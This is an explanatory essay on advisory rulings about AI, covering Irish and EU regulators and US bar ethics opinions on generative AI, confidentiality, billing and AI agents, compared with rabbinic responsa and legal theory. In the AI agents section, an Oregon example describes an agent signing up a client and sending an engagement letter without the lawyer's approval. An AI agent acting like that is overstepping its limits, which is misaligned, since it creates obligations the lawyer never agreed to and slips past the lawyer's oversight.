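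The report arranges the DPC's observations by subject, with chapters on legal basis, the right to object, data minimisation and children. Other firms can learn from it what the DPC usually criticises, but they apparently cannot read the recommendation on a particular product or compare what the DPC told two firms with similar plans. Britain's Hub helped far fewer firms but published eight of its answers.

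Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) sometimes turns private advice into a public rule. On December 4, 2026, it announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read, but had now promised not to. *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) calls such training a serious intrusion that "is not compliant with the GDPR". It adds that people who write to someone with an agent probably do not know that the agent can read their messages. The statement does not name the companies or give the full legal analysis, but it gives other developers with the same idea a plain answer, which the Board's opinion rarely does.

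Firms can ask the European Commission questions about the EU's AI Act, a separate law. Since October 2025, a team of experts working with the Commission's AI Office has taken questions through an online form, according to the Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* (2025). The announcement contains no promise to publish the answers or to protect firms that rely on them.

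## American bar associations' ethics opinions on generative AI

For about a century, American lawyers have been able to ask committees about their professional duties, and the committees publish their formal opinions. The questions concern rules of conduct that each state's supreme court adopts, and a lawyer who breaks them can lose the right to practise. Most states adapted their rules from a model by the American Bar Association (ABA), a voluntary national body that cannot discipline anyone.

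Committees of lawyers usually write the opinions. According to the State Bar of California's *Ethics Opinions*, anyone who cannot find an opinion on their question may request one. Under the Oregon State Bar's *Policy 15.300*, the committee's draft goes to the bar's board with any dissents, and the board can publish it, send it back or drop it.

Most of these opinions are advisory, although courts and disciplinary bodies may find them persuasive. In Virginia, however, an opinion approved by the state's supreme court "has the effect of law", as the law firm Allen & Allen (2019) wrote of an older opinion on fees. According to a ruling by that court, the state bar relied on the fee opinion when it accused a lawyer of keeping unearned fees.

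The American legal profession is a good test of whether a shared tradition helps separate advisers reach consistent answers. Lawyers have similar training, and the states use largely the same rules under the same numbers, with confidentiality in Rule 1.6 and fees in Rule 1.5. Some of the wording differs. Oregon, for example, forbids a "clearly excessive" fee, while Virginia requires a "reasonable" one.

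Most of the opinions on AI did not begin with a question from an individual lawyer. Oregon's committee took up the subject after the publicity about lawyers' use of AI in 2023. In August 2025 California's supreme court asked the state bar to consider AI agents, according to the State Bar of California's *Agenda Item 6.3*. Some committees invented cases in place of real questions, which the European Data Protection Board had not done. The Washington State Bar Association's *Advisory Opinion 202505* (2025) describes lawyers called Amanda, Frank, Lola and Maria and explains what each did wrong.

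### When the client must consent

Suppose a man is selling his piano factory because he has early Parkinson's disease. He has told his lawyer but not the buyer, who might offer less if he knew. The lawyer wants an AI tool to draft the contract from the whole file.

The ABA's ethics committee addressed the risk that generative AI poses to client confidentiality in Formal Opinion 512, published in July 2024. It was most concerned about tools that learn from what users enter, because facts from one client's file could appear in an answer to someone else. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering client information into such a tool. The client must understand the risk, so a standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough.

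Oregon State Bar's *Formal Opinion 2025-XXX* (2025), the draft that the bar's committee sent to its board, similarly distinguishes "open" models, which learn from users' data, from "closed" ones, which keep that data isolated. Using an open model requires informed consent or the removal of sensitive details. Alaska Bar Association's *Generative Artificial Intelligence & The Practice of Law* (2025) offers the same choice between consent and anonymising.

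Removing names may not be enough to hide a client's identity. The Oregon committee took this point from its 2011 opinion on lawyers who describe a case to a colleague as a hypothetical. If the facts are unusual enough to identify the client, the lawyer needs the client's consent first. The seller's lawyer could delete the seller's name, but "the owner of the county's only piano factory" would still identify him.

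The answers differ more if the lawyer uses a product made for law firms and the vendor promises not to train on the file or share it. Under the ABA's approach, the lawyer should check those promises but does not automatically need consent. The Oregon draft tells the lawyer to consider whether consent is required even for a closed model. The Alaska committee notes that a closed system may still leak information inside the firm. If a colleague once advised the buyer and the firm has barred him from this case, the shared tool could reveal the illness to him.

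In Washington, whether a lawyer needs consent depends on the tool and on how sensitive the information is, so the seller's diagnosis might require it even with a good contract. West Virginia seems to be the strictest. Internet For Lawyers' *Ethics Opinions Covering Lawyers' Use of Generative AI (Artificial Intelligence)* (2026) reports that lawyers there should consult clients before using AI tools and get their written consent.

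Washington's example makes its position harder to apply. Lola uses a tool that her firm bought and tested, and the committee faults her for entering a client's confidential information without his approval. But the committee also wrote that using a tool designed for lawyers, with contractual promises of confidentiality, may require no specific discussion with the client. It doesn't say whether Lola's vendor made such promises, so another lawyer can't tell whether she went wrong because of the contract, the medical subject of the case, or how much she relied on the tool.

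### Cloud storage, paper recycling and paralegals

The committees reached these answers largely by analogy with their own earlier opinions. In Oregon, lawyers should read an AI vendor's contract much as they would read one with a cloud storage company or a paper recycler. The comparison with a recycler fits because a firm that hands over old files has to know whether anyone will read them before they are pulped.

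The Alaska Bar Association reused its 2014 opinion on cloud computing, even quoting a sentence from it with the original term replaced by "[GAI]", for generative AI. The State Bar of Texas's *Opinion 705* likewise builds on the Texas committee's earlier opinions on cloud systems and on metadata, the hidden information in electronic documents. The Washington State Bar Association was more careful, borrowing the tests from its 2012 cloud opinion but explaining in a footnote that the two technologies are not equivalent. They are alike only in that both may hold client information, which is what matters for confidentiality.

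A storage company returns a file unchanged, but an AI tool writes new text that may be wrong. For that risk, the committees instead compared AI tools to people who work for the lawyer. A 2008 ABA opinion allows lawyers to outsource work but leaves them responsible for the result. Although Alaska's rule on assistants uses the word "person", the state's committee decided that the rule's standards should guide the use of AI, so a lawyer should check a tool's draft as she would check a paralegal's. This was easier than NHTSA's problem with the word "occupant", because the committee could borrow the standard without deciding that software is a person.

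### Billing for faster work

The opinions agree that lawyers who charge by the hour may bill only for the time they work. In Washington's example, a lawyer named Maria uses an AI tool to review a contract in 2 hours but bills for 10, the time the work would once have taken. She may bill only for the 2 hours, which include the time she spent checking the output. Opinion 512 takes the same position, drawing on a 1993 ABA opinion that barred lawyers from billing a second client for hours already billed to the first.

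Flat fees are more difficult. Suppose Maria's rate is $300 an hour, and she has always charged a flat $3,000 for this kind of review. If she keeps the fee, she now earns $1,500 an hour. The ABA's committee thought charging the same flat fee for much faster work "may be unreasonable". In Alaska, fees must be proportionate to the work performed and time spent, which would also make the $3,000 hard to defend.

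Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901* (2025), which the state's supreme court approved that November, takes nearly the opposite view. It says that charging the same non-hourly fee is not unreasonable in itself, because time is only one of several factors in Rule 1.5. It adds that lawyers need skill to prompt an AI tool and catch its mistakes, and that the client still gets the contract review. The opinion dismisses "contrary views" without naming anyone who holds them.

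The two positions are technically compatible, since a fee can be acceptable in some cases and excessive in others. But a Virginia lawyer would feel much safer keeping the $3,000 fee than a lawyer who had read only Opinion 512. The Virginia argument is stronger for a complicated contract than for a routine one that the tool handles with little help. It also relies partly on competition to lower prices over time, which requires clients to know how little work is involved. The opinion partly addresses this by requiring lawyers to explain the basis of the fee, especially when their time has fallen substantially. Lawyers wrote all of these opinions about what lawyers may charge.

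The State Bar of California's *Practical Guidance for the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes between the two. It suggests flat fees for predictable work, with the time savings built into "competitive rates".

| Body | When the client must consent | The same flat fee for faster work |
|---|---|---|
| ABA, 2024 | Before client information enters a tool that learns from it | May be unreasonable |
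| Alaska Bar Association, 2025 | Before client information enters a tool that may disclose it, unless the lawyer fully anonymises it | Fees must be proportionate to work and time |
| Oregon State Bar, 2025 draft | Before client information enters an open model, unless the lawyer effectively anonymises it, and sometimes even then | No separate answer |
| Washington State Bar Association, 2025 | Depends on the tool and the information | Suggests fees based on value as an alternative to hourly billing |
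| Virginia State Bar, 2025 | Outside the opinion's subject | Not unreasonable in itself |
| State Bar of California, 2026 | Before confidential information enters a tool with material risks | Suggests flat fees that build in the savings |

The committees also had to decide who pays for the software. The Oregon draft does not let lawyers divide the cost of a subscription among clients if they cannot work out the actual cost for each case. A lawyer who pays $200 a month and has 40 open cases may not simply add $5 to each bill. In California, a subscription for general office use is normally overhead, but a lawyer may pass on to the client a fee for using a special tool in one case if the fee agreement discloses it.

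### AI agents

By 2026 committees were also writing about AI agents. Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who tells an agent to "engage a person to become a client". The agent might collect the person's details and send an engagement letter without consulting the lawyer. In Oregon, a person who reasonably believes a lawyer represents him may already be a client, so the lawyer could owe duties to someone she has never heard of. The committee thought it "prudent" to require a lawyer's approval for such actions.

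The State Bar of California is firmer. Lawyers must not let an agent file documents, communicate with a court, or send client information outside the firm without appropriate human review. On confidentiality, it explains that a lawyer who types a prompt chooses which facts to include, but an agent connected to the firm's email and files may have continuous access to every client's information. The lawyer therefore has to limit what the agent can reach. If the connection created a material risk, the piano maker's consent alone would not be enough, because the agent could also read other clients' files.

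The California guidance gives no example of billing for an AI agent's work, but it is fairly clear how its rule on billing for actual time would apply. If an agent reviews documents for six hours overnight, the lawyer may charge for the time she spends setting it up and checking the results, but not for the six hours.

California's state bar has also proposed writing part of this into the official comments on its rules, though not into the rules themselves, according to Dent's *New guidance, proposed rule changes on generative AI in legal practice* (2026). Alabama's committee saw no need for new duties, writing in the Alabama State Bar's *Artificial Intelligence Use* that AI only puts old obligations into a new setting. Its opinion also covers AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026).

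### Do the committees read each other?

American bar associations cite one another's opinions much more than the four British regulators did in their published cases. The Washington State Bar Association quotes Opinion 512 on when to tell clients about AI and adds "we agree". It also cites opinions from Texas and Florida. The Oregon State Bar's opinion on chatbots relies on Florida and New York City for the point that a chatbot may mislead people if it does not identify itself as one.

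State bars also tell their members about opinions from elsewhere. In *Virginia's New Ethics Guidance*, Bays, an adviser at Oklahoma's bar, recommended the Virginia opinion as "timely and thoughtful" but noted that it applies only to Virginia lawyers. *New Alaska Ethics Opinion on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), on the Washington bar's blog, NWSidebar, pointed out a detail about confidential search prompts. The blog's *Oregon Issues Ethics Opinion on AI in Law Practice* (2025) was less favorable, describing Oregon's opinion as "not plowing any new ground."

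A committee may cite another opinion without having weighed it. The Alaska Bar Association lists 14 documents from other bodies that it thinks "reached similar conclusions", including West Virginia's opinion, which takes a stricter approach to consent, and one from Michigan that is mainly about judges. In halakhah, later authorities are preferred on the assumption that they have considered the earlier ones. A list in a footnote is weak evidence that a committee has done so. The Virginia opinion, by contrast, disagrees with others without citing them.

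Some of the agreement also comes from copying. Mississippi's opinion repeats a passage from Opinion 512 word for word, according to an article in the National Law Review. The passage allows "less independent verification or review" of tools designed for legal work, particularly when a lawyer's past experience gives her reason to trust them. The article argues that both committees are wrong. In Washington's example, which supports this criticism, Lola stopped checking her tool carefully because it had worked well before. If several committees adopt the same sentence, their agreement is little better evidence than the first committee's opinion.

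But copying cannot explain all of the similarity, because Florida, California, Kentucky, West Virginia and the District of Columbia issued guidance before the ABA did. According to Thompson Hine's *Most Recent ABA Opinion Provides Comprehensive Ethics Guidance on Generative AI Use*, these early documents identified nearly the same rules as Opinion 512. The shared model rules probably account for most of this overlap. They set out the duties for each committee to discuss, but offered less guidance on how much time should count in judging a flat fee.

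### Invented citations since 2024

Lawyers have continued to file AI-generated briefs that cite cases that do not exist. By October 2025 a public database had 116 American cases in which courts found or implied that a lawyer had done this, according to Cooper (2025), in *Ethical Use of Generative AI for Criminal Defense Lawyers*. Federal appeals courts were still dealing with the problem in early 2026:

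- In February the Fifth Circuit (2026) fined a lawyer $2,500 for failing to check a brief that AI had largely written, and for not being open about it afterwards.
- On March 11 the Fourth Circuit (2026) publicly admonished a lawyer over a brief that raised similar concerns.
- Two days later the Sixth Circuit ordered two Tennessee lawyers to pay $15,000 each, as well as their opponents' legal fees. LawSites' *Sixth Circuit Slaps Steep Sanctions on Two Lawyers for Fake Citations* (2026) notes that the court did not find that AI was responsible.

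These cases show that the opinions did not end the practice, but not that they failed, because nobody knows how many lawyers checked their citations after reading an opinion. The count could have risen even if the average lawyer became more careful, since lawyers were using AI more and courts had become more alert to the problem. A better test would compare the rate of such cases before and after each state published its opinion, using states without one as a control.

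It is equally hard to credit the opinions when lawyers behave well. The Fifth Circuit thought lawyers had no excuse for ignorance by 2026. In the passage that AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes, the court pointed to news stories, training sessions, scholarly articles and judges' warnings, but not ethics opinions. The opinions may still have had an indirect effect, because trainers use them. For example, Browning and Brescia, in *Use (and Abuse) of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law*, put Opinion 512 first in a packet of teaching materials, ahead of opinions from Florida, Texas and New York City.

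There is no obvious example of a court basing a sanction on Opinion 512. Citing it might add little anyway, because courts have long had their own powers to punish false filings. The Sixth Circuit's principle that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation "however generated" would apply equally to citations supplied by a careless human assistant. Courts are also setting their own expectations for opposing lawyers. A California appeals court fined one lawyer $10,000 but refused to award the other side its legal fees, partly because that side had not reported the invented citations. The ABA Journal reports that judges have since more strongly criticised opponents who fail to report them.

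Surveys are not much help either. Legal AI Governance, a website that tracks state rules, reports that only 23 per cent of Washington bar members think the current ethics rules adequately cover generative AI. That figure measures satisfaction with the rules, and a lawyer could know the state's opinion well and still want better rules, or be satisfied without having read it.

The sanctions also concern a different duty from the two questions about consent and billing. A false citation appears in a public document that the other side has every reason to check, whereas a client rarely finds out that a lawyer pasted his medical history into a chatbot or billed 10 hours for 2 hours of work. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made invented citations notorious, the court sanctioned the lawyer over the citations, but his prompts had also revealed detailed client information, as the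 Washington State Bar Association points out.

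## Where the comparison with responsa holds and where it fails

The table compares responsa with the six official and professional rulings on AI. "Outsiders" are people who are affected by an answer but did not ask for it.

| System | Who asks | Who answers | Does the adviser publish reasons? | Whom the answer binds | Must the next decision-maker address it? | How conflicts end | Do outsiders get a hearing? |
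|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsa | A person, a community or a local rabbi | A decisor | Usually | The asker, by religious duty | Yes, if he wants other scholars to accept his ruling | One view often prevails in time, but some conflicts never end | Not as a rule |
| US road safety agency's letter to Google | A manufacturer | The chief counsel | Yes | Nobody | No | The agency withdraws the letter or amends the standard | No |
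| US consumer finance bureau's letters to Upstart | A lender | Staff in 2017, the bureau in 2020 | Hardly any | Nobody in 2017; the bureau from 2020, while the letter lasted | No | The bureau ends the letter or changes its policy | No |
| Britain's AI and Digital Hub | A firm | Two or more of four regulators | Yes, in eight cases | Nobody | No | Each regulator keeps its own view | No |
| South Korea's confirmation procedure | A firm | The minister | Apparently not so far | In practice, the firm | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
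| European Data Protection Board's opinion | A national authority | The Board, which consists mainly of such authorities | Yes | No firm | Yes, national authorities must take "utmost account" of it | A binding decision, a court ruling or new legislation | Yes, at one online event |
| American bar associations' opinions | A lawyer, or the committee itself | A committee of lawyers | Yes | Usually nobody; in Virginia, lawyers, once the state's supreme court approves | No, but committees often do | Each state keeps its own answer | Clients have no evident role |

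A responsum binds the person who asked for it, who may not then ask another scholar for permission. An official letter, if it binds anyone, usually binds the office that wrote it. Upstart was free to give up its second letter, and did, while the bureau had promised not to act against the company while the letter lasted. The Korean procedure is closer to the rabbinic pattern, because a firm whose product the minister classes as high-impact must accept the resulting duties.

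Publishing reasons is not enough to make later officials deal with them. Britain's regulators published eight answers and apparently never cited one in another. Later officials deal more with the reasons published by the European board and the bar committees. In both, people who do the same job under similar rules answer one another's questions, as rabbis do. The shared profession may not be the whole explanation, since EU law requires national authorities to take account of the Board's opinions. But Washington's bar committee read the American Bar Association's opinion even though no law required it to.

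Outsiders do badly almost everywhere, including under the rabbis, so regulators have little to learn from the rabbis on this point. Governments can end a conflict more easily because they can change the rule. The road safety agency is now trying to remove the brake pedal requirement, which it could not get around by interpretation, whereas no rabbinic body can settle the question of brain death for all Jews.

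### Cover on law as meaning

If answers accumulate only among people who already agree on what their rules are for, regulators can follow the rabbis' example only in part. The American legal scholar Robert Cover gave an influential account of why such agreement might be necessary in "Nomos and Narrative" (1983). In his view, as Levine (1998) summarises it, rules have no meaning apart from the stories that surround them, so law is a world people live in as well as a set of rules they obey. For example, the kinds of work that halakhah forbids on the Sabbath look arbitrary without the story of the Israelites' sanctuary.

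Cover called such a world a *nomos* and described two patterns in it. In the "paideic" pattern, people share commitments and have strong obligations to each other as members of one community. In the "imperial" pattern, institutions enforce rules that apply to everyone, and people owe each other little beyond refraining from violence. In My Jewish Learning's interview *From the Academy* (2009), Suzanne Last Stone, a professor of Jewish law at Yeshiva University, describes imperial law as a system of social order and paideic law as a system of meaning. She says Cover based the paideic pattern on his understanding of halakhah.

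Most regulation is closer to the imperial pattern. The maker of the voice agent for futures customers could register its supervisor, keep every recording and still think the registration rule pointless. That causes no trouble unless the rule's wording is unclear. Then somebody has to decide what registration is for, and the firm and the regulator may have no shared view to start from.

*Let a Thousand Nomoi Bloom?* (Brooks 2006) doubts that either pattern exists. Cover wrote that paideic communities celebrate their law rather than criticise it. Brooks objects that real communities do criticise themselves, as Americans did when they came to reject slavery. He also thinks imperial law could not survive on ties as weak as Cover describes, because people learn its norms by living together. The history of halakhah supports his point about criticism, since some of the sharpest attacks on the *Shulhan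 Arukh* came from rabbis.

Cover conceded that no legal world is wholly paideic or wholly imperial, and that all of them need enough common meaning to survive. Brooks takes this to mean that the theory describes no actual society. The concession is the most useful part of the theory for advisory rulings, because it makes shared commitment a matter of degree. A regulator needs only enough agreement about purposes for a stranger to read an answer and apply it correctly to a different product.

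### Stone's warning about borrowing

After Cover's article, American legal scholars increasingly presented halakhah as a system that stays coherent without state enforcement, even though people interpret and practise it differently. Stone (1993), in *In Pursuit of the Counter-Text*, answered that halakhah can do this because it is religious, and its interpreters and followers stand in a relationship with God. She concluded that no secular theory of justice could readily hold American law together in the same way.

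In Hayyim ben Bezalel's view, conflicting opinions are all words of the living God, so a scholar can think his colleague wrong and still regard the colleague's ruling as part of the same law. Upstart and its monitor had no comparable reason to accept each other's conclusions, and their dispute over how to assess the lending model ended in an impasse.

The warning applies most strongly to anyone hoping to rebuild American law on the rabbinic model. An official who tells a company whether its software must register is attempting much less. Stone also saw similarities between the two systems. In the interview with My Jewish Learning, she described both as mainly common law systems, in which law develops through decided cases, and both as organised around an authoritative text with a long history of interpretation. *Suzanne Last Stone* (Libson and Mermelstein, 2024) reports that she has looked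 to Jewish law for concepts rather than for rules to adopt. In that spirit, a regulator could adopt the habit of responding to earlier rulings before departing from them, though a rabbi's reasons for caring about those rulings would be harder to adopt.

### The size of an olive

Even in religious communities, people used to learn the law only partly from written answers. In *Rupture and Reconstruction* (1994), the historian Haym Soloveitchik argues that earlier generations of Orthodox Jews absorbed a way of life from parents, friends and neighbours. For example, observant families keep separate dishes, sinks and towels for milk and meat, a practice daughters learned largely from their mothers. Written halakhah requires little of this, and it does not require separate dishes for cold food.

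Practice could also be more lenient than the texts. Halakhah forbids sorting on the Sabbath, yet anyone who eats fish separates the bones from the flesh. In the late nineteenth century, a scholar tried to justify this with arguments that Soloveitchik finds very unpersuasive. Soloveitchik thinks the scholar must have known they were weak. But the scholar assumed that a valid explanation had to exist, because otherwise observant Jews had been breaking the Sabbath for some twenty centuries.

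Later generations lost this confidence. At the Passover meal, each person must eat a piece of matzah the size of an olive. In the eighteenth century, two of the most famous Talmudists argued that the customary piece should be about twice as big, but everybody kept eating the usual amount. Around 1940 Avraham Karelitz, the rabbi who classed closing an electric circuit as building, also argued for doubling it. Within a decade people had begun to follow him, and by the 1990s the larger piece was almost obligatory among younger observant Jews, who trusted a calculation more than what they had seen their parents do.

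Eleff's *Response* dates the growing dependence on texts from the late nineteenth century and says it flourished after the Holocaust, when Jews could no longer rely on memory for the old practices. In Soloveitchik's essay, earlier Jews had law from both imitation and texts, and each could correct the other. Many readers took him to be describing a simple shift from a society of imitation to one of texts. According to The Jewish Press (2022), he has always insisted that parts of this reception were serious misunderstandings.

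AI firms and their regulators have had to depend on texts from the start. Nobody learned to run a voice agent by watching careful companies do it, so there is no settled practice against which to check a written answer. Soloveitchik's account suggests that people in this position tend to become stricter, and some of the evidence on AI is consistent with that. Korean start-ups increasingly assume that their products are high-impact, and some carmakers inferred from the letter to Google that they could not certify cars the agency could not test. These firms also faced possible penalties, which would have made them cautious anyway.

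But Soloveitchik's account is also evidence that written answers can be useful without a living practice. Halakhah continued to govern Orthodox Jews' lives after they came to rely much more on texts. They had, however, kept the religious commitment that Stone considers essential.

### Traditions among lawyers and regulators

Lawyers and regulators have interpretive traditions of their own. Seligman and Stone's *Text, Tradition, and Reason in Comparative Perspective* introduces the papers from a 2004 conference on law and religion. The conference's premise was that legal and religious traditions share an interpretive structure and have the same difficulty reconciling founding texts, past interpretations and reason. Stone co-wrote this introduction, so her earlier warning should not be read as a claim that secular law has no tradition.

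Legal practice supports this reply. Securities lawyers search old no-action letters for similar facts, and bar committees draw on their opinions on cloud storage when writing new ones on AI. Lawyers' shared training limits which readings their colleagues will take seriously, regardless of their religious beliefs.

The reply is weaker for AI than for many other subjects, because an AI product seldom belongs to one profession. Each of the four British regulators read its own statutes in its own way, and the health forum had to combine the results itself. The engineers who update a model usually have no legal training. American agencies also change their views when a new government replaces their leaders, as the Federal Trade Commission did over the writing tool Rytr. Rabbis change their minds too, but usually for other reasons.

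A shared tradition does not guarantee agreement either. In the interview, Stone gives the example of war, on which the halakhic sources are sparse. Some modern jurists have concluded that halakhah forbids war, others that they should create a new Jewish law of war, and others that they may adopt international norms. All of them cite precedents, and she thinks their answers reflect different contemporary ideologies. Scholars also disagree about the underlying theory. In *Halakha and Legal Theory*, Stone (2010) calls the role of morality in the development of halakhah one of the most intractable questions for academic researchers.

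The tradition at least gave both sides common material to argue about. Tendler and Bleich reached opposite conclusions on brain death, but both had to account for the same Talmudic sources, so a reader can find exactly where they disagree. The bureau's first letter gave Upstart's critics no similar material. The serious drawback is that the argument over brain death has lasted for more than half a century. A government that can settle a question by statute has less need for a shared tradition, provided that it eventually does so.

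### An experiment with past decisions

If regulators lack a common tradition for AI, they might be able to build one from cases. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2025) tested part of this idea by asking whether people apply a group's standards more accurately when they consult its past decisions instead of its written rules.

Chen and Zhang used two tasks. In one, 35 participants decided whether to keep or remove comments on the discussion site Reddit. They came from the Reddit communities r/Games, r/Coronavirus and r/AmItheAsshole, where people ask strangers to judge their personal conflicts. In the other, 60 people from a survey platform rated the toxicity of social media posts from 1 to 5. All 60 had often seen toxic posts, and Chen and Zhang grouped them by whether they had also been targets of such posts.

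Some participants worked from written guidelines. Others saw the 15 past cases that a computer ranked as most similar to the new one, with the decision in each, and marked those they thought applied. The marked cases determined the answer, with a tie-breaking rule for when they conflicted. For example, a participant might mark four earlier advertisements as precedents for a comment on r/Games that advertises a chat group. If moderators removed all four, the answer is "remove", even if she would have kept the comment.

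An answer counted as accurate if it matched what the moderators had done or, for toxicity, the group's average rating. Chen and Zhang then repeated the test with a language model, GPT-4 Turbo, in place of the participants. The table shows the percentage-point gain in accuracy from using past cases instead of rules.

| Group | People | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Had often seen toxic posts but not been a target | 16.7 | 23.6 |
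| Had often seen toxic posts and been a target | 19.1 | 20.8 |
| r/Coronavirus | 23.3 | 23.9 |
| r/Games | 16.0 | 32.9 |
| r/AmItheAsshole | 3.3 (not significant) | 10.6 (not significant) |

The gains are large in four of the five groups, although the human result for r/Coronavirus comes from a single batch of ten comments. Chen and Zhang suspect that r/AmItheAsshole was different because its moderators tended to be lenient in doubtful cases.

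The gains depended on making the precedents binding. After marking the cases, participants also gave a verdict that could depart from the precedents. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than verdicts based on rules. (On r/AmItheAsshole they were 20 points more accurate, and the reason is unclear.) This is a problem for most of the systems in the first table, including the rabbinic one, because they let a later decision-maker depart from an earlier answer. Chen and Zhang did not test free verdicts with the language model because the cases would not all fit in one prompt, though they should now.

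The experiment shows that cases can pass on standards a group already has. Moderators had already decided what belonged on r/Games, and the participants used these forums themselves. The experiment does not show that cases can create common standards where none exist, which is the problem with a new AI product. The language model's results are more encouraging, because it belonged to none of the groups and still gained more than the people did in all five groups. But its training data probably included a good deal of Reddit, so it may already have learned some of these standards.

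The number of cases matters too. Participants had 15 similar cases for each new one, while Britain's Hub published eight in total, on widely different subjects. In simulations with fewer cases, three to five seemed to be enough for some groups, but accuracy on r/Games was still improving at ten. Participants weren't given reasons for the decisions, but they could probably manage without them because they had so many similar cases to compare. Someone with only one or two relevant cases depends much more on the reasoning.

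### Agreeing on cases without agreeing on theory

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares training AI models with how judges decide cases. Caputo draws on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein to explain how people who disagree about fundamental values can still build a body of law. Sunstein argues that judges often reach "incompletely theorized agreements", in which they accept a result and a fairly narrow reason for it without settling any deeper principle. Later judges reason from these results by analogy, and modest principles gradually emerge.

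The rabbinic consensus on electric switches is an extreme example. Rabbis agree on the ruling but don't share even a narrow reason for it, so later judges have little to extend to a new device.

Sunstein also acknowledges a more general weakness of analogy. Any two things are alike in countless ways, so a judge needs some test of which similarities matter, and analogy cannot supply that test. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a father who takes off his hat before entering a church, to show his son how to behave. The boy cannot tell from this one act which details to copy. A similar concern appears in the Talmud, about students who derive the law from watching their teacher decide a case. A boy who goes to church every week will probably work it out, much as Soloveitchik's families learned the right amount of matzah, but a firm that reads one letter has only one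 example to learn from.

Sunstein replies that reasoning from grand principles is more dangerous. He cites *Buck v. Bell*, in which Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld compulsory sterilisation. Holmes used analogies, but Sunstein thinks he really relied on a broad idea of public welfare that he had not tested against comparable cases. In later work Sunstein accepted that analogy needs some theory.

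Caputo would therefore use principles and cases together. Members of the public would choose principles for an AI model and then decide sample cases. If people who chose different principles reached the same result in a case, developers could treat that result as fixed. The proposal is sensible but untested. Nobody had trained a language model on such a collection of cases when Caputo wrote the paper. He has since begun working with the researchers behind the case-law experiments, so his support for their approach is not independent evidence.

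In *Public Constitutional AI*, Abiri (2024) thinks the community has to come first. The AI company Anthropic trains its models to follow written principles that it calls a constitution. Abiri objects to a private company choosing these principles for everyone else. He also argues that AI systems lack the shared meanings and norms that help people accept a human official's decision as legitimate.

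He proposes that the public in each jurisdiction write an AI constitution through hearings, citizens' assemblies and online consultations. Developers would have to use it in training every leading model that operates there. AI courts would decide concrete cases, building a case law to guide how models apply the constitution's general principles.

Abiri's plan answers the objection about tradition more directly than the experiment does, because the courts would be interpreting a text that the public had written. Abiri also concedes much of the objection, since he does not rely on cases alone to create a political community. He calls the plan a thought experiment that depends on two unproven premises: that AI will transform power relations, and that training on written principles works as its developers claim. The courts would also need a steady supply of cases, because a constitution that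 a whole country can agree on will probably use words as general as "fair", and a firm could not predict much from the first few decisions.

### Asking in order to obey

Even if regulators developed a tradition as rich as the rabbis', the people consulting them would still have different motives. A woman who asks a rabbi whether she may use a device on the Sabbath normally wants to keep the Sabbath. If he wrongly permits the device, she fails to keep it, so she has a reason to mention an awkward detail, such as a sensor that records her movements. A firm that asks about its lending model may sincerely want to lend fairly, but it also benefits from a permissive answer, even a wrong one, because the letter may protect it from enforcement and reassure investors.

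The difference is only one of degree. The Talmud forbids people to take a question to a second scholar in search of permission, which suggests that some believers did so. Some firms ask because they are unsure what to do, like the small businesses that needed the Hub's help to work out what their question was. But a rabbi can usually rely on the asker's conscience, while a regulator has to require certified facts and withhold protection from firms that leave something out.

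### When somebody else bears the risk

The asker's motive matters more when other people would suffer from a wrong answer. The woman with the Sabbath question bears most of the consequences herself. A wrong answer about a lending model harms applicants, and a wrong answer about a self-driving car can kill a pedestrian. Suppose a letter protects a lender whose model assesses 100,000 applicants a year and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of them, or 3,000 people over three years. Those people had no chance to comment on the lender's request and may not know that the letter exists.

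Halakhah also deals with risks to other people. When the Israeli rabbinate permitted heart transplants, which put the donor and the recipient at risk, it attached conditions much like those a regulator would set. Much of the procedure around official answers may therefore come from the risk to other people rather than from the lack of a religious tradition.

### The power to punish

A regulator can fine a firm or order a recall, while most people who ignore a rabbi today face no legal penalty. This contrast was weaker in the past. As Stone points out in the interview, Jewish law took its characteristic shape in cohesive, partly self-governing communities under foreign rule. Isserles could threaten Polish Jews with excommunication for buying a book he had prohibited.

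An official answer is more valuable when it comes from a regulator that can punish, because a promise not to act means little from a body without that power. But the power to punish also makes asking riskier, as the Hub's warning about later enforcement showed.

A regulator with state power must also treat competitors alike. A rabbi may rely on a lenient minority opinion for one person in serious need and give the next person a stricter answer. But when the American tax authority exempted one computer manufacturer and taxed its rival, a court ordered it to refund the rival. A regulator therefore has less freedom than a rabbi to tailor an answer to the person asking.

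### Products that change after the answer

A light switch works much the same way for decades, so a ruling about it stays relevant. Rabbis can rule differently when the facts change, but they often do so slowly. The Israeli rabbinate permitted heart transplants 18 years after Feinstein had condemned them. At the rate Upstart was releasing major versions of its lending model, the company would have released 27 in that time.

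The rabbinic preference for later authorities helps a judge choose between two answers to the same question, but after a software update it may be unclear whether the question is still the same. Chen and Zhang's experiment avoided this problem because a Reddit comment does not keep changing after moderators have approved it.

An official could partly deal with this by naming the facts on which an answer depends, so that the firm's engineers can tell when an update ends its protection. Isserles did something similar in 1550, when he made his ban last only until Katzenellenbogen's edition had sold out, so buyers did not need to ask him whether it still applied.
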